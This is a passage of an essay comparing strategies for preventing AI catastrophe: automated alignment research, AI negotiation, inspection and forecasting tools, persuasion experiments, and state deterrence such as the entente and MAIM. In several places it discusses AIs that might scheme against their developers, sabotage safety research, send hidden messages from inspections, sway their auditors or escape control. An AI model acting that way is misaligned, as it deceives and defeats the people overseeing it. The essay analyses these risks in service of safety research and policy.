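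Carlsmith supports serious work on restraint but rejects the view that people concerned about safety should do nothing else. He values a pause mainly because it gives alignment research more time, and he thinks AIs could do far more of that research in the time than the few human researchers could. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI would use the time to make humans intelligent enough to solve alignment. Carlsmith replies that most ways of doing this depend on slow biological processes and would need a pause of more than a decade, and he does not expect a pause to last that long.

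### Objections to the safety loop

One critic denied that safety research has a feedback loop comparable to the one in capabilities research. The critic argued that safety research is permanently behind, because models are not obviously more useful for it than for capabilities work and commercial incentives favour capabilities. In the critic's view, each advance seems likely to widen the gap, and only some kind of halt would give safety an advantage.

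A defender replied with a hypothetical company whose AIs match the best human experts and try hard to do what the company wants, even on tasks that are difficult to check. If these AIs supply the equivalent of three million years of human labour each year and the company devotes 20% of it to safety, two months yield 100,000 years of safety work, as much as 10,000 people would do in a decade. The critic answered that the example assumes the AIs are already aligned, which is the point to be proved. The defender agreed that this was the crux. He put the chance that AIs at this level would by default be scheming, or secretly working against their makers, at about 40%, though he thought ordinary research could lower it.

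Carlsmith quotes a similar complaint from Connor Leahy and colleagues, who say that the whole approach "has an ordering error" because developers need alignment before they can use AIs safely. Forethought's ordering argument favours whatever helps to put protection before danger, and by Leahy's reasoning automated alignment research fails that test. The sweet spot is Carlsmith's reply, since an AI that cannot take over is useful even if nobody has fully aligned it. He still lists three objections that he considers fundamental:

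- People may be unable to judge whether an AI's safety work is any good.
- AIs that want power may deliberately do safety work badly while doing other work well.
- AIs capable enough to help may also be capable enough to take over.

A commenter named John objected to this list. He felt the essay was anchored on social reality because it classified the worries people express instead of the ways future AIs might fail. Carlsmith conceded that the series risked being too attached to the existing discussion, and agreed that it is generally better to write about failures than objections. He then asked John which important considerations were missing.

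John had raised a substantive objection. He asked whose safe limit and whose AIs the model describes, since different developers have different ones and humanity's survival depends on all of them. Carlsmith replied that he had named this complication in an earlier essay and had preferred a simple model. The simple model is fair for explaining the loops, but it leaves out the problem that the pivotal act was supposed to solve. In the toy formula, a safety loop that works perfectly for one developer hardly lowers the yearly risk while the other nine projects continue. Safety progress reduces the risk from the others only if they can obtain the methods and choose to use them.

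Speeding up helpful tools may also speed up AI in general. If the work that brings virus screening forward by four months also brings the dangerous model forward by one, a gap of one month remains. The risk is then 2%, still far below 7.8%, but everybody has a month less to prepare for everything else. In its appendices, Forethought says that some applications, such as negotiation tools, are so far from the core of AI research that they could affect its pace only by adding to the general excitement or drawing talented people away from other AI work, and that these effects are probably very small. Automated research is different, because methods for automating one field may help to automate another. For such tools, Forethought recommends weighing the benefit of having them early against the disadvantage of reaching advanced AI sooner. The objection therefore applies most strongly to automated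 research, Carlsmith's favourite application.

### Evidence from 2026

By 2026 there was some evidence about both loops, most of it from Anthropic. In April, the company's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) opened by asking whether alignment research can keep up now that frontier models help to develop their successors. In August, Chen, Wen and Kirchner's *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* described an experiment they ran in Anthropic's fellowship programme. They chose ten kinds of misbehaviour that public tests can already measure, including deception, flattery of the user, and giving in to "jailbreaks", which are tricks for getting round a model's rules. AI agents then proposed training methods and data to reduce each failure without making the model much less capable.

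The agents' best methods significantly reduced all ten failures. They also worked on a test the agents had not optimised for, in long simulated conversations designed to provoke misbehaviour, and on models up to 4.7 times larger than the one the agents had worked on. For comparison, 28 experienced human researchers had up to eight hours to devise their own methods. Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception and the humans 20%.

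The comparison favours the agents, because they could test their methods and try again, while each human submitted a method without a chance to revise it. Some of the difference may therefore come from the number of attempts. However, giving the agents the humans' ideas to start with did not improve their results, which suggests that they did not lack good initial ideas. The other limitation is that the agents improved scores on tests that already existed. The paper's title, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), reflects this by using "well-characterized" where the blog post used "reliably". Yudkowsky fears failures that nobody knows how to measure before it is too late. Chen and colleagues say that it is hard to measure whether automating alignment research speeds up progress towards aligned AI.

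*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (May 2026) concerns the harder kind of work. It sets aside cases where AIs sabotage the research, or where they find no solution and everyone knows it. Even then, it argues, important parts of alignment research are vague tasks that people cannot supervise well, so the results may look convincing while containing errors that neither humans nor AIs notice. Developers would then build the next, more capable model, falsely believing they had aligned it. In the example of the two loops, this is a developer who thinks its safe limit is 12 when it is really 9. Such a developer might be in more danger than one who knows that its research has failed and so has a reason to stop.

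On the capabilities side, The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reported in June that Claude was writing most of Anthropic's code, faster than people could review it. In September, Anthropic reported that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. It acknowledged using its own models to make these ratings.

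All these figures come from Anthropic or from people in its programme, and they concern Anthropic's own models. Impressive numbers help the company sell AI and persuade governments to take the pace of AI seriously, so both motives could bias the figures upwards. The figures also can't be compared to learn which loop is faster, because the August experiment shows what agents can do on ten selected problems, while the September figure is about a company's actual work.

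The problem with code review suggests how the safety loop might fall behind. Anthropic, as The Next Web reported, calls it a textbook example of Amdahl's law, a computing rule that when one part of a process gets faster, the slowest remaining part sets the pace. If, hypothetically, human checking takes up 10% of capabilities work, automating everything else can make that work at most ten times faster. If checking takes up 40% of alignment research, the limit is two and a half times. Such a difference is plausible because developers can often see whether a model has become more capable by giving it tasks, while nobody has an equally simple test for whether it would behave well once it had the chance to take over. The August experiment fits this account, since the agents did well where a test existed and they could check their own work. By the same reasoning, new tests may be more useful than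 new agents, which supports Forethought's advice to devise ways of grading the work.

Anthropic, which published the most favourable evidence for the safety loop, also called in its June report for a way to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development worldwide and verify that everybody complies.

### Who has to agree, and who can refuse

The two papers overlap a good deal but give different answers to the five questions.

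| | Forethought | Carlsmith |
|---|---|---|
| Who acts? | Anyone able to build, fund or promote a tool | Mainly AI developers and safety researchers, with governments for enforcement |
| Do those affected consent? | Mostly, since people choose to use the tools; less so for treaty enforcement | Nobody needs to consent to research or better security; the targets of cyberattacks do not |
| What changes? | p through safety research, h through screening and security, N or p through agreements | p through safety progress and risk evaluation, h through a sturdier world, N through restraint |
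| What must the AI do, and what must people trust it with? | Forecast, negotiate, inspect and do research; people must trust its judgement and its discretion | Do safety research that people cannot fully check, without sabotaging it |
| What happens to a developer who refuses? | Nothing, unless others use the tools to enforce a treaty | Anything from nothing to a cyberattack or military force |

The greatest change from the pivotal act is in what the AI has to do. No single system has to defeat the rest of the world on its first attempt, and much of the work is small tasks that people can check and repeat. People still have to trust the AI, especially in automated alignment research, where a mistake can pass unnoticed from one generation of models to the next.

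The developers who refuse are still the hard case. Suppose automated safety research lets eight of the ten projects in the toy formula lower p from 5% to 0.5%, while the other two ignore the new methods. With h at 50%, the yearly risk falls from 22% to about 7%, and the ten-year risk from 92% to about 51%. The two that refused would alone create a ten-year risk of about 40%. Forethought offers those two better forecasts and better deals, which may persuade them. Carlsmith hopes for the same, but his list also includes the means to shut them down.

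## AI tools for coordination and sensemaking

Whether better forecasts and better deals could influence those two projects depends on how the tools work and who uses them. The idea of tools for coordination and sensemaking (Forethought calls the sensemaking tools "epistemic") is older than Forethought's March 2025 plan.

In January 2024 Lukas Finnveden's *Project ideas* listed ways to make AI more likely to give people good advice and less likely to be used to spread false beliefs. He credited many of the ideas to a fellow researcher, Carl Shulman. Finnveden made his main argument that August in Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* He thinks the vast majority of powerful people do not want AI to take over, but many underestimate the risk, so most of the danger comes from "unforced errors". His estimate of the chance of a takeover would more than halve if he expected people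 to hold well-calibrated beliefs about the risk.

In 2025, the Future of Life Foundation funded such work through its *Fellowship on AI for Human Reasoning*, which offered stipends of $25,000 to $50,000 for twelve weeks, from July to October, to people who would start building tools for coordination and epistemics. The foundation wrote that the fellowship "could be decisive in averting existential risk". That wording is close to the definition of a pivotal act, although the fellowship funded only short pilot projects. In December, Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025) described tools that people could build with near-term AI. *Design sketches for a more sensible world* lists the wider series, which ranges from forecasting to automated negotiation.

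### Delegates and inspectors

In an interview about Forethought's plan, Lizka Vaintrob explained why negotiations among many parties go badly. People talk informally, do research, make a formal proposal, discuss it, perhaps vote, and then revise it. Each round costs so much that they manage only a few, and organisers often limit the number of parties to keep the process manageable. She would give every party an AI delegate:

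1. Each party tells its delegate what it wants, what it would give up, and what the delegate may reveal.
2. The delegates exchange drafts, and each one accepts, rejects or amends what it receives.
3. They repeat this far more often than people could.
4. Each delegate shows its owner the best draft and explains how it affects the owner's priorities.
5. The owners say yes or no.

If ten issues are open and each has three possible settlements, there are 59,049 possible packages. A committee that discusses five drafts considers hardly any of them. Negotiating more issues together can also make agreement easier, because a party that cares most about inspections can give way on something else.

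Developers that negotiate through AI delegates can still be tempted to lie. Suppose one developer would accept a pause of at most ten months, its rival wants at least four, and a neutral AI mediator picks the midpoint, seven. If the first developer claims that its limit is five months, the mediator proposes four and a half. If the rival also claims to need at least eight, the mediator finds no overlap and there is no deal, although both would have accepted any pause of four to ten months. A delegate whose honesty others can check is also at a disadvantage because it cannot exaggerate or go back on its word, as a person bargaining for himself can. Its owner may do worse in early negotiations and gain only later, from a reputation that few individuals could build.

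The AI inspector deals with a different obstacle, secrecy. In Vaintrob's example, one state wants to prove that it is not using a large stock of computing power for something both sides have forbidden, without showing what it is using the computers for. The rival state supplies an AI system that it trusts, and the first state gives this system access to everything, including where the data centre is and what runs there. The system reports to the rival only whether the first state is keeping the agreement. Both sides then check that the system has been reset to its condition before the visit, so that it retains none of the secrets. Vaintrob's interviewer, Fin, saw the same problem in the sale of a news story, where an editor will not pay without knowing the story and the seller cannot tell it without giving it away.

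A single yes-or-no answer reveals little, but twenty are enough to pick out one site from a million, so the parties would have to fix the questions beforehand. They would also have to make sure that the inspector has no hidden way of sending messages home. The hardest problem is that the inspected state controls what the inspector sees, and could show it faked records or a harmless data centre built for the purpose. An inspector that only reads what its hosts hand over would be easy to fool, so it would need to ask for more, compare records with one another, and perhaps look around with cameras and robots. The idea is still at an early stage, and Vaintrob says people have explored various arrangements "a bit".

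### What verification changes

Forethought points out that some agreements fail even though everyone would welcome them, because nobody trusts the others to comply. In the example below, which uses invented values, two developers can each slow down or race in secret. Each values the outcome at 0.7 if both slow down and at 0.4 if both race. If only one races, the outcome is worth 0.8 to the racer and 0.2 to the other developer. In the lower half of the table, an inspector catches secret racing half the time, early enough for the honest developer to start racing too, so both end up with 0.4.

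| One developer's choice | The other slows down | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| No inspector: slow down | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| No inspector: race | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Inspector: slow down | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Inspector: race | 0.6 | 0.4 |

Without an inspector, each developer does better by racing, whatever the other does. Both race and get 0.4, though each would get 0.7 if neither raced. With the inspector, a developer who cheats an honest partner gets 0.8 half the time and 0.4 the other half, an average of 0.6. That is less than 0.7, so neither has a reason to cheat.

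With these values, the inspector needs to catch only a little more than a quarter of the cheating. If undetected cheating were worth 1 instead of 0.8, the inspector would have to catch half. If undetected cheating is worth 0.8 but the inspector wrongly accuses an honest developer 10% of the time, and any accusation ends the agreement, it has to catch almost a third of real cheating, and the agreement is worth about 0.64 to each side instead of 0.7.

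The last column shows that even with the inspector, racing is still the better reply to a rival who races, so each developer will slow down only if it expects the other to do the same. Verification has turned a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt like the one in Carlsmith's example of two countries. With the values given there, a country should go slowly only if it puts the chance that its rival will do the same above about 63%. Negotiators still have to build that confidence, perhaps with the help of trusted forecasts.

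The table also has only two players. If a third developer stays outside the agreement and would overtake the other two when they slow down, slowing down might be worth less than 0.4 to each of them. Those two would then race even under perfect inspection.

### Forecasts with a public record

Forecasting is easier to check than most kinds of judgement, because forecasts can be compared with what happens. A common measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Someone who gives an event an 80% chance scores 0.04 if it happens and 0.64 if it does not. Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. Averaged over hundreds of questions, the scores show whose forecasts to trust. Vaintrob suggests that AI could also grade pundits' statements and publish their track records. The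 design sketches include "ambient superforecasting", a service as easy to use as a search engine that would give probabilities as good as those of superforecasters, who consistently beat others in forecasting tournaments.

Finnveden describes how developers might train such a system. For forecasts of the next day's news, some AIs would write questions, others would answer them, and others would grade the answers against the next day's paper, which could provide almost unlimited practice. There is less data for forecasts up to a year ahead, so developers would try different ways of reasoning and teach the system those that worked. Results for forecasts beyond a year would come too late to learn from, so people would have to judge the reasoning themselves. To prepare them, he suggests having a team deliberately make the AI's shorter-range forecasts subtly misleading. If people fell for these,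 they should assume that a scheming AI could also mislead them about the long run.

Testing a forecaster on past events would be quicker, but a language model has usually read about those events in training. Researchers can limit their questions to events after its training ended, but a news article may have been updated since its date and reveal the outcome. Halawi and colleagues, whose 2024 system Finnveden cites, avoided this by letting the system read only a few websites with reliable dates, which cut it off from most of the web.

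AI forecasting results were already respectable in 2024. The title of Halawi and colleagues' paper claimed that language models were approaching human level, and according to another paper, several models together rivalled the accuracy of a human crowd. Metaculus, a forecasting site, had started a series of contests for bots alone. These results suggested that accuracy would not remain the main obstacle, and AI models have improved a great deal since then.

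An AI's forecasting record is least informative about the risk of an AI catastrophe, which is the question that matters most here. One forecaster might put the chance of a catastrophe this year at 1% and another at 10%. If none happens, their Brier scores are 0.0001 and 0.01, a difference too small to show which forecast was better. If one does happen, nobody may be left to score them. People would have to trust the AI's forecasts of catastrophe because it did well on smaller questions, such as when a model would first pass a certain test.

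For fact-checking, Forethought proposes a version of Community Notes that would work across the internet. Readers would see added context beside potentially misleading content if a large proportion of readers found that context helpful. A companion tool would highlight rhetoric. Requiring approval from many readers protects well against partisan notes, but it works less well when most people share the same mistake. Vaintrob recalls that few people treated ventilation as important early in the COVID pandemic, so readers might have voted down a note advising schools to open their windows.

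Finnveden would also have independent evaluators test AI systems and report what share of a system's statements are clearly true or clearly false, whether it tells different audiences contradictory things, and whether people answer questions about a subject better or worse after discussing it with the system. He warns that a law against AI falsehoods could become a tool for political agendas. *Lab leaks, black holes, and eggs* announces a competition for tools that would help with three disputes: the origins of COVID-19, whether the Large Hadron Collider could create black holes, and whether eggs are good for people. The organisers want analyses that later investigators can reuse and refine.

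### A machine that drafts common ground

The best-known experiment on AI and agreement predates most of these proposals. In April and May 2023, Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested an AI mediator they called the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. They published the results in *Science* in 2024. According to *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026), a representative sample of 5,734 UK residents took part. The machine combined two language models. One wrote candidate statements for a group from its members' opinions, and the other predicted how strongly the members would endorse each statement. The participants then criticised the resulting statement, and the machine revised it.

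*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that a little over 56% of participants preferred the AI's statements to those written by human mediators. This is a real but modest advantage, since 50% would have meant a tie. Participants also rated the AI's statements higher for clarity, informativeness and fairness. The revised statements took account of minority objections and did not simply follow the majority. But the participants were members of the public discussing political questions, without the secrets and competing interests of two AI developers.

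Later writers disagree about what the machine's goal should be. Volpe argues that Habermas did not regard consensus as the goal of deliberation, so a system that searches for it may get in the way of people reasoning for themselves. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) defines "common ground" as propositions that people accept for the purposes of a conversation without necessarily believing them deeply. It also says that such a system could report that a group agrees on one point and disagrees on another.

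This modest kind of common ground suits rival developers, who could agree on a pause without agreeing why it is needed. But an AI tool that looks for the statement most people will endorse may favour vague wording, because people who disagree can each interpret it in their own way. Such wording would ruin an agreement that inspectors have to check, since they cannot judge whether a developer has complied with a term whose meaning the parties never settled.

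AI mediators can handle far more opinions than participants have time to discuss. *Habermolt* (2026) notes that people must still read, write and return as the discussion develops, and proposes letting AI representatives deliberate for them. These representatives are similar to Vaintrob's delegates, but they act for citizens rather than states.

### The same skills used to sway people

An AI that can explain a policy well can also argue for it. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders in four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. Most of the researchers were from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute.

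In the first experiment, each participant rated one of ten British policy proposals from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human, and rated it again. A typical conversation had six exchanges and lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about a nonpolitical topic. The human persuaders were 132 ordinary online workers, 87 of the best performers from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants, and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the ten proposals, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

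| Human persuaders | Points they moved people, compared with the control group | AI's lead in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers from the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI moved people by about 13 points in the first experiment. In the second, 43 of the debaters returned after eight hours of coaching with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. They improved by about one point, which could be chance. Among people who initially opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24–34% for the human groups. In the final experiment, the AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real money for Save the Children.

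The AI's lead over the coached debaters came mostly from speed. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its lead disappeared. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that the AI wins by supplying more information faster.

This helps the case for sensemaking tools in one respect, because it suggests that people change their minds when given many relevant facts. But the AI argued for an assigned position, and the researchers measured agreement with that position. They cite earlier work in which AI persuaded people to adopt conspiracy beliefs and other work in which it persuaded people to drop them. Finnveden wants "asymmetric persuasion", AI that is much better at convincing people of truths than of falsehoods. In 2024 he cited one test in which models seemed better at this. The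 2026 experiments did not test for this asymmetry.

The participants gave their second rating immediately after a text conversation, and a minister with advisers might be harder to persuade. Hackenburg and colleagues also warn that an AI with bad aims could influence the people who audit it. An AI inspector should therefore report in a fixed format, because if it is allowed to explain its findings at length, it might also argue for them.

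### Getting people to use them

Superforecasters existed long before AI, but governments have mostly not used them. Finnveden guesses that forecasting methods help, but not enough for an outsider who uses them to beat an experienced professional, and that professions change their habits slowly. He expects people to adopt AI more easily because developers already measure it with numbers and because its other advantages will eventually make people want it. One reason he gives for starting early is that people may support a method for finding the truth while they still assume it will confirm their beliefs, and oppose it once they know it will not.

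Vaintrob, who repeatedly said she was worried about adoption, would rather improve the chatbots and platforms that people already use. She proposes a public test of how much better informed people are after using a product, so that companies compete to score well. She would also build tools for particular users, such as officials who cannot use ordinary products for security reasons. In April 2026, Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* went further and argued that, as AI takes over research, anyone willing to use enough computing power will be able to build strong tools quickly, and that the hard part will then be getting people to trust the right ones.

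The early signs are mixed. The *Almost Intelligent Revolution* paper describes a later study in which people were less willing to join a deliberation if AI ran it, especially if they already distrusted AI. Participants saw none of the AI's work, so people may dislike the idea of an AI mediator but still like what it writes. The World Economic Forum's *How AI helps diplomats scale inclusion in global climate negotiations* (2025) describes AI-supported facilitation around the climate talks in Bonn and a group of officials from international organisations who want to use it elsewhere. But Digital Watch's *How AI Is Transforming Diplomacy and Conflict Management* reports "pilotitis" in public bodies, where pilot projects multiply and few people evaluate them. *AI for epistemics* suggests that most of the task may be getting people to want an accurate picture, which better software may not achieve.

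### Cartels, coups and threats

Tools that make agreements easier also make bad agreements easier. Companies that fix prices face the same choice as the developers in the table. They all gain if everyone keeps prices high, but each gains more by secretly undercutting the rest, which is one reason cartels collapse. With the table's values, an inspector that caught slightly more than a quarter of the cheating would hold the cartel together. An agreement among AI companies to slow down resembles a cartel that cuts production, so outsiders would need a way to tell whether the companies were protecting the public or their profits.

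A coup is harder to organise than a cartel because the plotters have to find each other first. If a general needs twenty officers and each one he approaches has a 10% chance of reporting him, the chance that nobody does is about 12%. A confidential matching service that revealed names only after twenty officers had signed up would remove most of that risk. Forethought's warning that small cliques could use coordination tools to gain power therefore applies most to confidential tools. A tool that helps a town meeting find consensus in public is much less useful to conspirators. *AI for civilizational sanity*, a conversation between Owen Cotton-Barratt and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, discusses whether such technology is more likely to lead to healthy cooperation or collusion.

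Another danger of commitment tools is that they can make threats as credible as promises. Suppose a country threatens to cut the undersea cables that both it and its rival depend on unless the rival closes its data centres. The rival may not believe this, because cutting the cables would also hurt the country making the threat. But if an AI would cut them automatically, and an inspector could confirm that nobody can stop it, the rival has to take the threat seriously. The advantage then goes to whoever commits first, so both sides have a reason to hurry. If both commit before either notices the other's commitment, both threats are carried out. Forethought adds that humanity might use such tools to bind itself permanently to choices it is not yet wise enough to make.

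An AI system that negotiates for governments, settles their disputes and inspects their laboratories would know a great deal and could influence many of their decisions, so a misaligned system or a hacker would gain a lot by controlling it. But much of this work may not need the most capable models. Older models, which are less likely to be able to scheme effectively, could do the same tasks in parallel, and people could investigate wherever their answers differ.

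### Would it stop the next developer?

In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky predicted that however much an AI improved public debate, the next laboratory would destroy the world within six months, or an open-source group would do so within a year if somebody stopped that laboratory. He was clearly right that arguments can't physically prevent anyone from training a model, but it is uncertain whether better understanding would lead people to stop in time.

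The payoff table partly supports him. Both developers in it know every number and still race when there is no inspector, because secret racing really is worth 0.8 to them. A perfectly informed public discussion would not help them. But if secret racing were actually worth 0.3, because the AI would probably escape its owner's control, a developer who knew this would slow down whenever its rival did, even without an inspector. Racing in the mistaken belief that it was worth 0.8 would be one of Finnveden's unforced errors. How useful the sensemaking tools could be therefore depends on whether the people who run AI projects are wrong about the danger or understand it and race anyway. On Yudkowsky's view of the danger, almost everybody who is racing is making an error, and correcting it should matter a great deal.

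*Good AI epistemics as an offramp from the intelligence explosion* argues that AI advisers with good judgement might recognise that AI is improving itself too fast to be safe and help people pause it. The advice would be most useful inside the leading company, but that company also trains the adviser and profits from its own progress. Hackenburg and colleagues' results suggest that AI could persuade many people to support or oppose a pause. A company that opposed one could use the same technique with a better model and more money.

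Yudkowsky's strongest argument is about time. Inspectors that can detect a fake data centre do not exist, trust takes years to build, and he allowed six months. His conclusion does not follow if AI that can improve institutions arrives several years before AI that can destroy them, but it probably does if the gap is only months, unless people have already built the tools and learned to trust them. Even his own institute, MIRI, has moved towards needing such tools. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2026) relies on independent verification, and governments would have to believe in the danger before they signed it. His claim holds for sensemaking tools used alone against a developer who refuses to listen, but it is much weaker against a combination of tools that changes what governments believe and what they can check.

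### Users, bystanders and refusers

The plan depends on the people who build the tools and on the companies, officials and citizens who use them, so none of them can carry it out alone. The parties to an agreement consent to it, as do readers who choose to consult a forecast or a note, but the tools can also affect people who haven't consented. A cartel's customers never agreed to the inspector that checks its members' compliance, and a voter may not know that the stranger arguing with him is an AI, or who is paying for it.

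The tools don't directly change N, p or h. They can help people reach agreements that lower N or p, and a good forecast can lower h if a government prepares for the predicted events. The size of these effects depends on how people use the tools, so no one can credibly estimate it in advance.

The AI has to read, draft, compare and answer questions, and today's systems can already do simple versions of most of this. People also have to trust it to be honest and discreet, and they have to trust an AI inspector to detect deception by a state that has capable AI of its own. Misplaced trust might go unnoticed for years, because an inspector that a state has fooled gives the same report as one that has correctly found nothing wrong.

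A developer can refuse to use the tools without penalty, but refusing would become evidence of cheating. At present, refusing proves little because honest developers also have good reason to keep out inspectors, who might steal their secrets. If an inspector really forgot what it saw, most honest developers could let it in. Suppose that one developer in five is cheating, and that 90% of cheats but only 10% of honest developers refuse inspection. A developer who refuses would then have about a 69% chance of being a cheat. The others would know whom to worry about, but would need some other way to make that developer stop.

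## States and treaties as the means of stopping rival developers

When a developer refuses every inspection and every deal, only those with power over its territory, its chips or its government can stop it. In 2022 Critch wanted somebody other than a rival laboratory to hold that power, and since 2024 the most prominent plans have assigned it to states. That choice answers some of his objections, because people already expect governments to police companies and run armies. But a government that wants to stop a foreign developer has to deal with another government, which may have nuclear weapons.

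### The entente

In October 2024 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay mostly about the good that AI could do. The physicist Max Tegmark, in *The Hopium Wars* (2024), quotes its central passage on world politics, which describes a strategy that Amodei and the RAND Corporation, an American policy institute, call the entente. Under this strategy, a coalition of democracies secures its chip supply, develops powerful AI quickly, and blocks or delays its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. It uses AI to gain military superiority and offers a share of AI's benefits to any country that supports its efforts to promote democracy, much as the American Atoms for Peace programme of the 1950s offered civilian nuclear technology. As more countries accept, the remaining adversaries eventually do better by taking the same bargain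 than by competing.

Amodei says the coalition's advantage may be only temporary. He hopes it will be enough to settle the rivalry for good, which he calls an "eternal 1991", after the year the Soviet Union collapsed. Under his plan, adversaries would give in because they could not win a fight, and he does not propose attacking anyone's laboratory. The coalition would get both its weapons and the prosperity it offers from AI, so it would have to trust its AI with military power before anyone else had comparable systems, and probably in a hurry.

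Tegmark objects that hurrying defeats the purpose. He says the winner of an arms race ends up better off than the loser, but in a "suicide race" both sides lose if either finishes. He thinks the race to AGI is a suicide race because developers are closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it. He argues that if the West races, China almost certainly will too, and both will neglect safety. According to Tegmark, Amodei agrees that AI could escape human control and simply predicts that the coalition will not let it happen.

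A commenter on Tegmark's essay suggested that the real disagreement is about which is worse, losing control of AI or living under permanent authoritarian rule. To illustrate with invented numbers, let a democratic future be worth 1 and extinction 0. Suppose that racing gives the democracies their lead but carries a 20% risk of extinction, while restraint carries a 5% risk and, if humanity survives, a 50% chance that an authoritarian state comes to dominate the world. Racing is then worth 0.8, and restraint is worth less unless one values the authoritarian world at more than about 0.68. If racing instead carries a 60% risk of extinction, it is worth 0.4, and restraint is worth 0.475 even to somebody who thinks permanent dictatorship is as bad as extinction. The entente is therefore a reasonable bet for people who think alignment is fairly easy, but a very bad one for anyone who shares Yudkowsky's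 pessimism about alignment.

*AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that even if the coalition's AI is perfectly obedient, its rivals will see the military build-up as a threat and arm themselves. The essay warns of a world war in which both sides use AI. Amodei has partly addressed the fear of what a victorious coalition might become. According to The Decoder, he published another essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, in January 2026, and its central demand is that democracies use AI only in ways that do not make them more like their autocratic adversaries. That might reassure the coalition's own citizens, but it gives the Chinese government no reason to feel safer.

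Tegmark would have each country adopt national safety standards for AI out of self-interest, as countries already do for medicines and aircraft. Companies could sell any "tool AI", meaning AI that people can control, that meets the standards. AGI would have to wait until its makers could offer quantitative guarantees like those regulators require for nuclear reactors, where he puts the accepted risk of a meltdown below 0.0001% a year. Once the United States and China have such standards, Tegmark expects them to have an incentive to join in "strong-arming the rest of the world" into following. Like the entente, his plan ends with the strongest states making others stop, although there would be two of them and they would have accepted the same rules at home.

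### Threatening to break a rival's data centre

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) doubt that rivals would wait for anyone's terms. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. They consider a proposed American "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence, in which the government would gather chips and researchers in the desert. Satellites would easily spot the site, and a large fraction of the necessary researchers would be Chinese nationals. China would fear being at America's mercy if the project succeeded and dying with everyone else if the Americans lost control, so China would attack the project before it was finished.

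Hendrycks and colleagues think this vulnerability can keep the peace. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state that tries to gain a monopoly on superintelligence should expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt, so it does not try. The threats form a ladder:

1. Spies collect information about the rival's project.
2. Insiders or hackers secretly degrade the training of the AI, in the way that the Stuxnet virus damaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges.
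3. Hackers openly attack the data centre's cooling or the power plants that supply it.
4. Missiles or other weapons destroy the data centre.
5. The attacker threatens targets that have nothing to do with AI.

Nothing on this ladder requires advanced AI. This is the biggest difference from *AGI Ruin*, where Yudkowsky inferred that if people could stop the other developers without superintelligence, they could already do it. Hendrycks and colleagues reply in effect that states already can. They write in an answer to frequently asked questions that a pivotal act would involve a possibly private actor using advanced AI, whereas deterrence relies on capabilities and incentives that states have today. They deny calling for attacks on foreign data centres, but they do advise states to prepare more ways of attacking them over the internet, so that nobody has to use missiles.

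Hendrycks and colleagues borrow several precautions from the Cold War. States should agree on what each rung means, so that nobody mistakes a cyberattack for the start of a war. They should build large data centres far from cities and avoid fortifying them, just as the United States and the Soviet Union limited missile defences in 1972 because an invulnerable side might be tempted to strike first. Hendrycks and colleagues also think fortification would be hard, because an underground data centre could take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one, and a rival could sabotage it during construction. Inspections, perhaps by AI inspectors like Vaintrob's, would help states tell a dangerous project from a data centre that runs chatbots.

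According to *Against racing to AGI* (2025), which is sympathetic to deterrence, the threats could escalate into war and are more likely to slow AI development than to halt it permanently. If a project needs three years of undisturbed work and sabotage stops it for six months in every twelve, it finishes in about six years. If AI projects become very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, according to the essay, only the threat of missiles would remain, and a state would have to choose between doing nothing and committing an act of war. This is a problem for anyone who supports both deterrence and better computer security, because every improvement that keeps thieves and rogue AIs out of a data centre also removes a milder alternative to a missile strike.

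Speed is a further difficulty. Hendrycks and colleagues are most worried about an "intelligence recursion", in which AIs do all the research on their successors, and they say that even a tenfold acceleration would fit a decade of progress into a year. At that rate, if a rival takes two months to notice, confirm and decide, the project makes as much progress before the first attack as it would have made in twenty months at the old pace. The rival therefore has to act on early and ambiguous signs, which makes mistakes more likely. Inspections would help, but a state about to start a recursion has every reason to delay the inspectors for a few weeks.

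Hendrycks and colleagues' best answer to most of these objections is that the standoff is not supposed to last for decades. A 5% chance of breakdown each year would compound to about 40% over ten years. They hope that states will use the time to build trust and eventually carry out a slow recursion together, with international supervision and an agreed division of the benefits. They recommend a risk tolerance close to the one they say the physicist Arthur Compton set for the first atomic test, a three in a million chance of igniting the atmosphere. They say little about how governments that have spent years planting malicious code in each other's data centres would come to trust each other enough to carry out a recursion together.

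### MIRI asks governments for a halt

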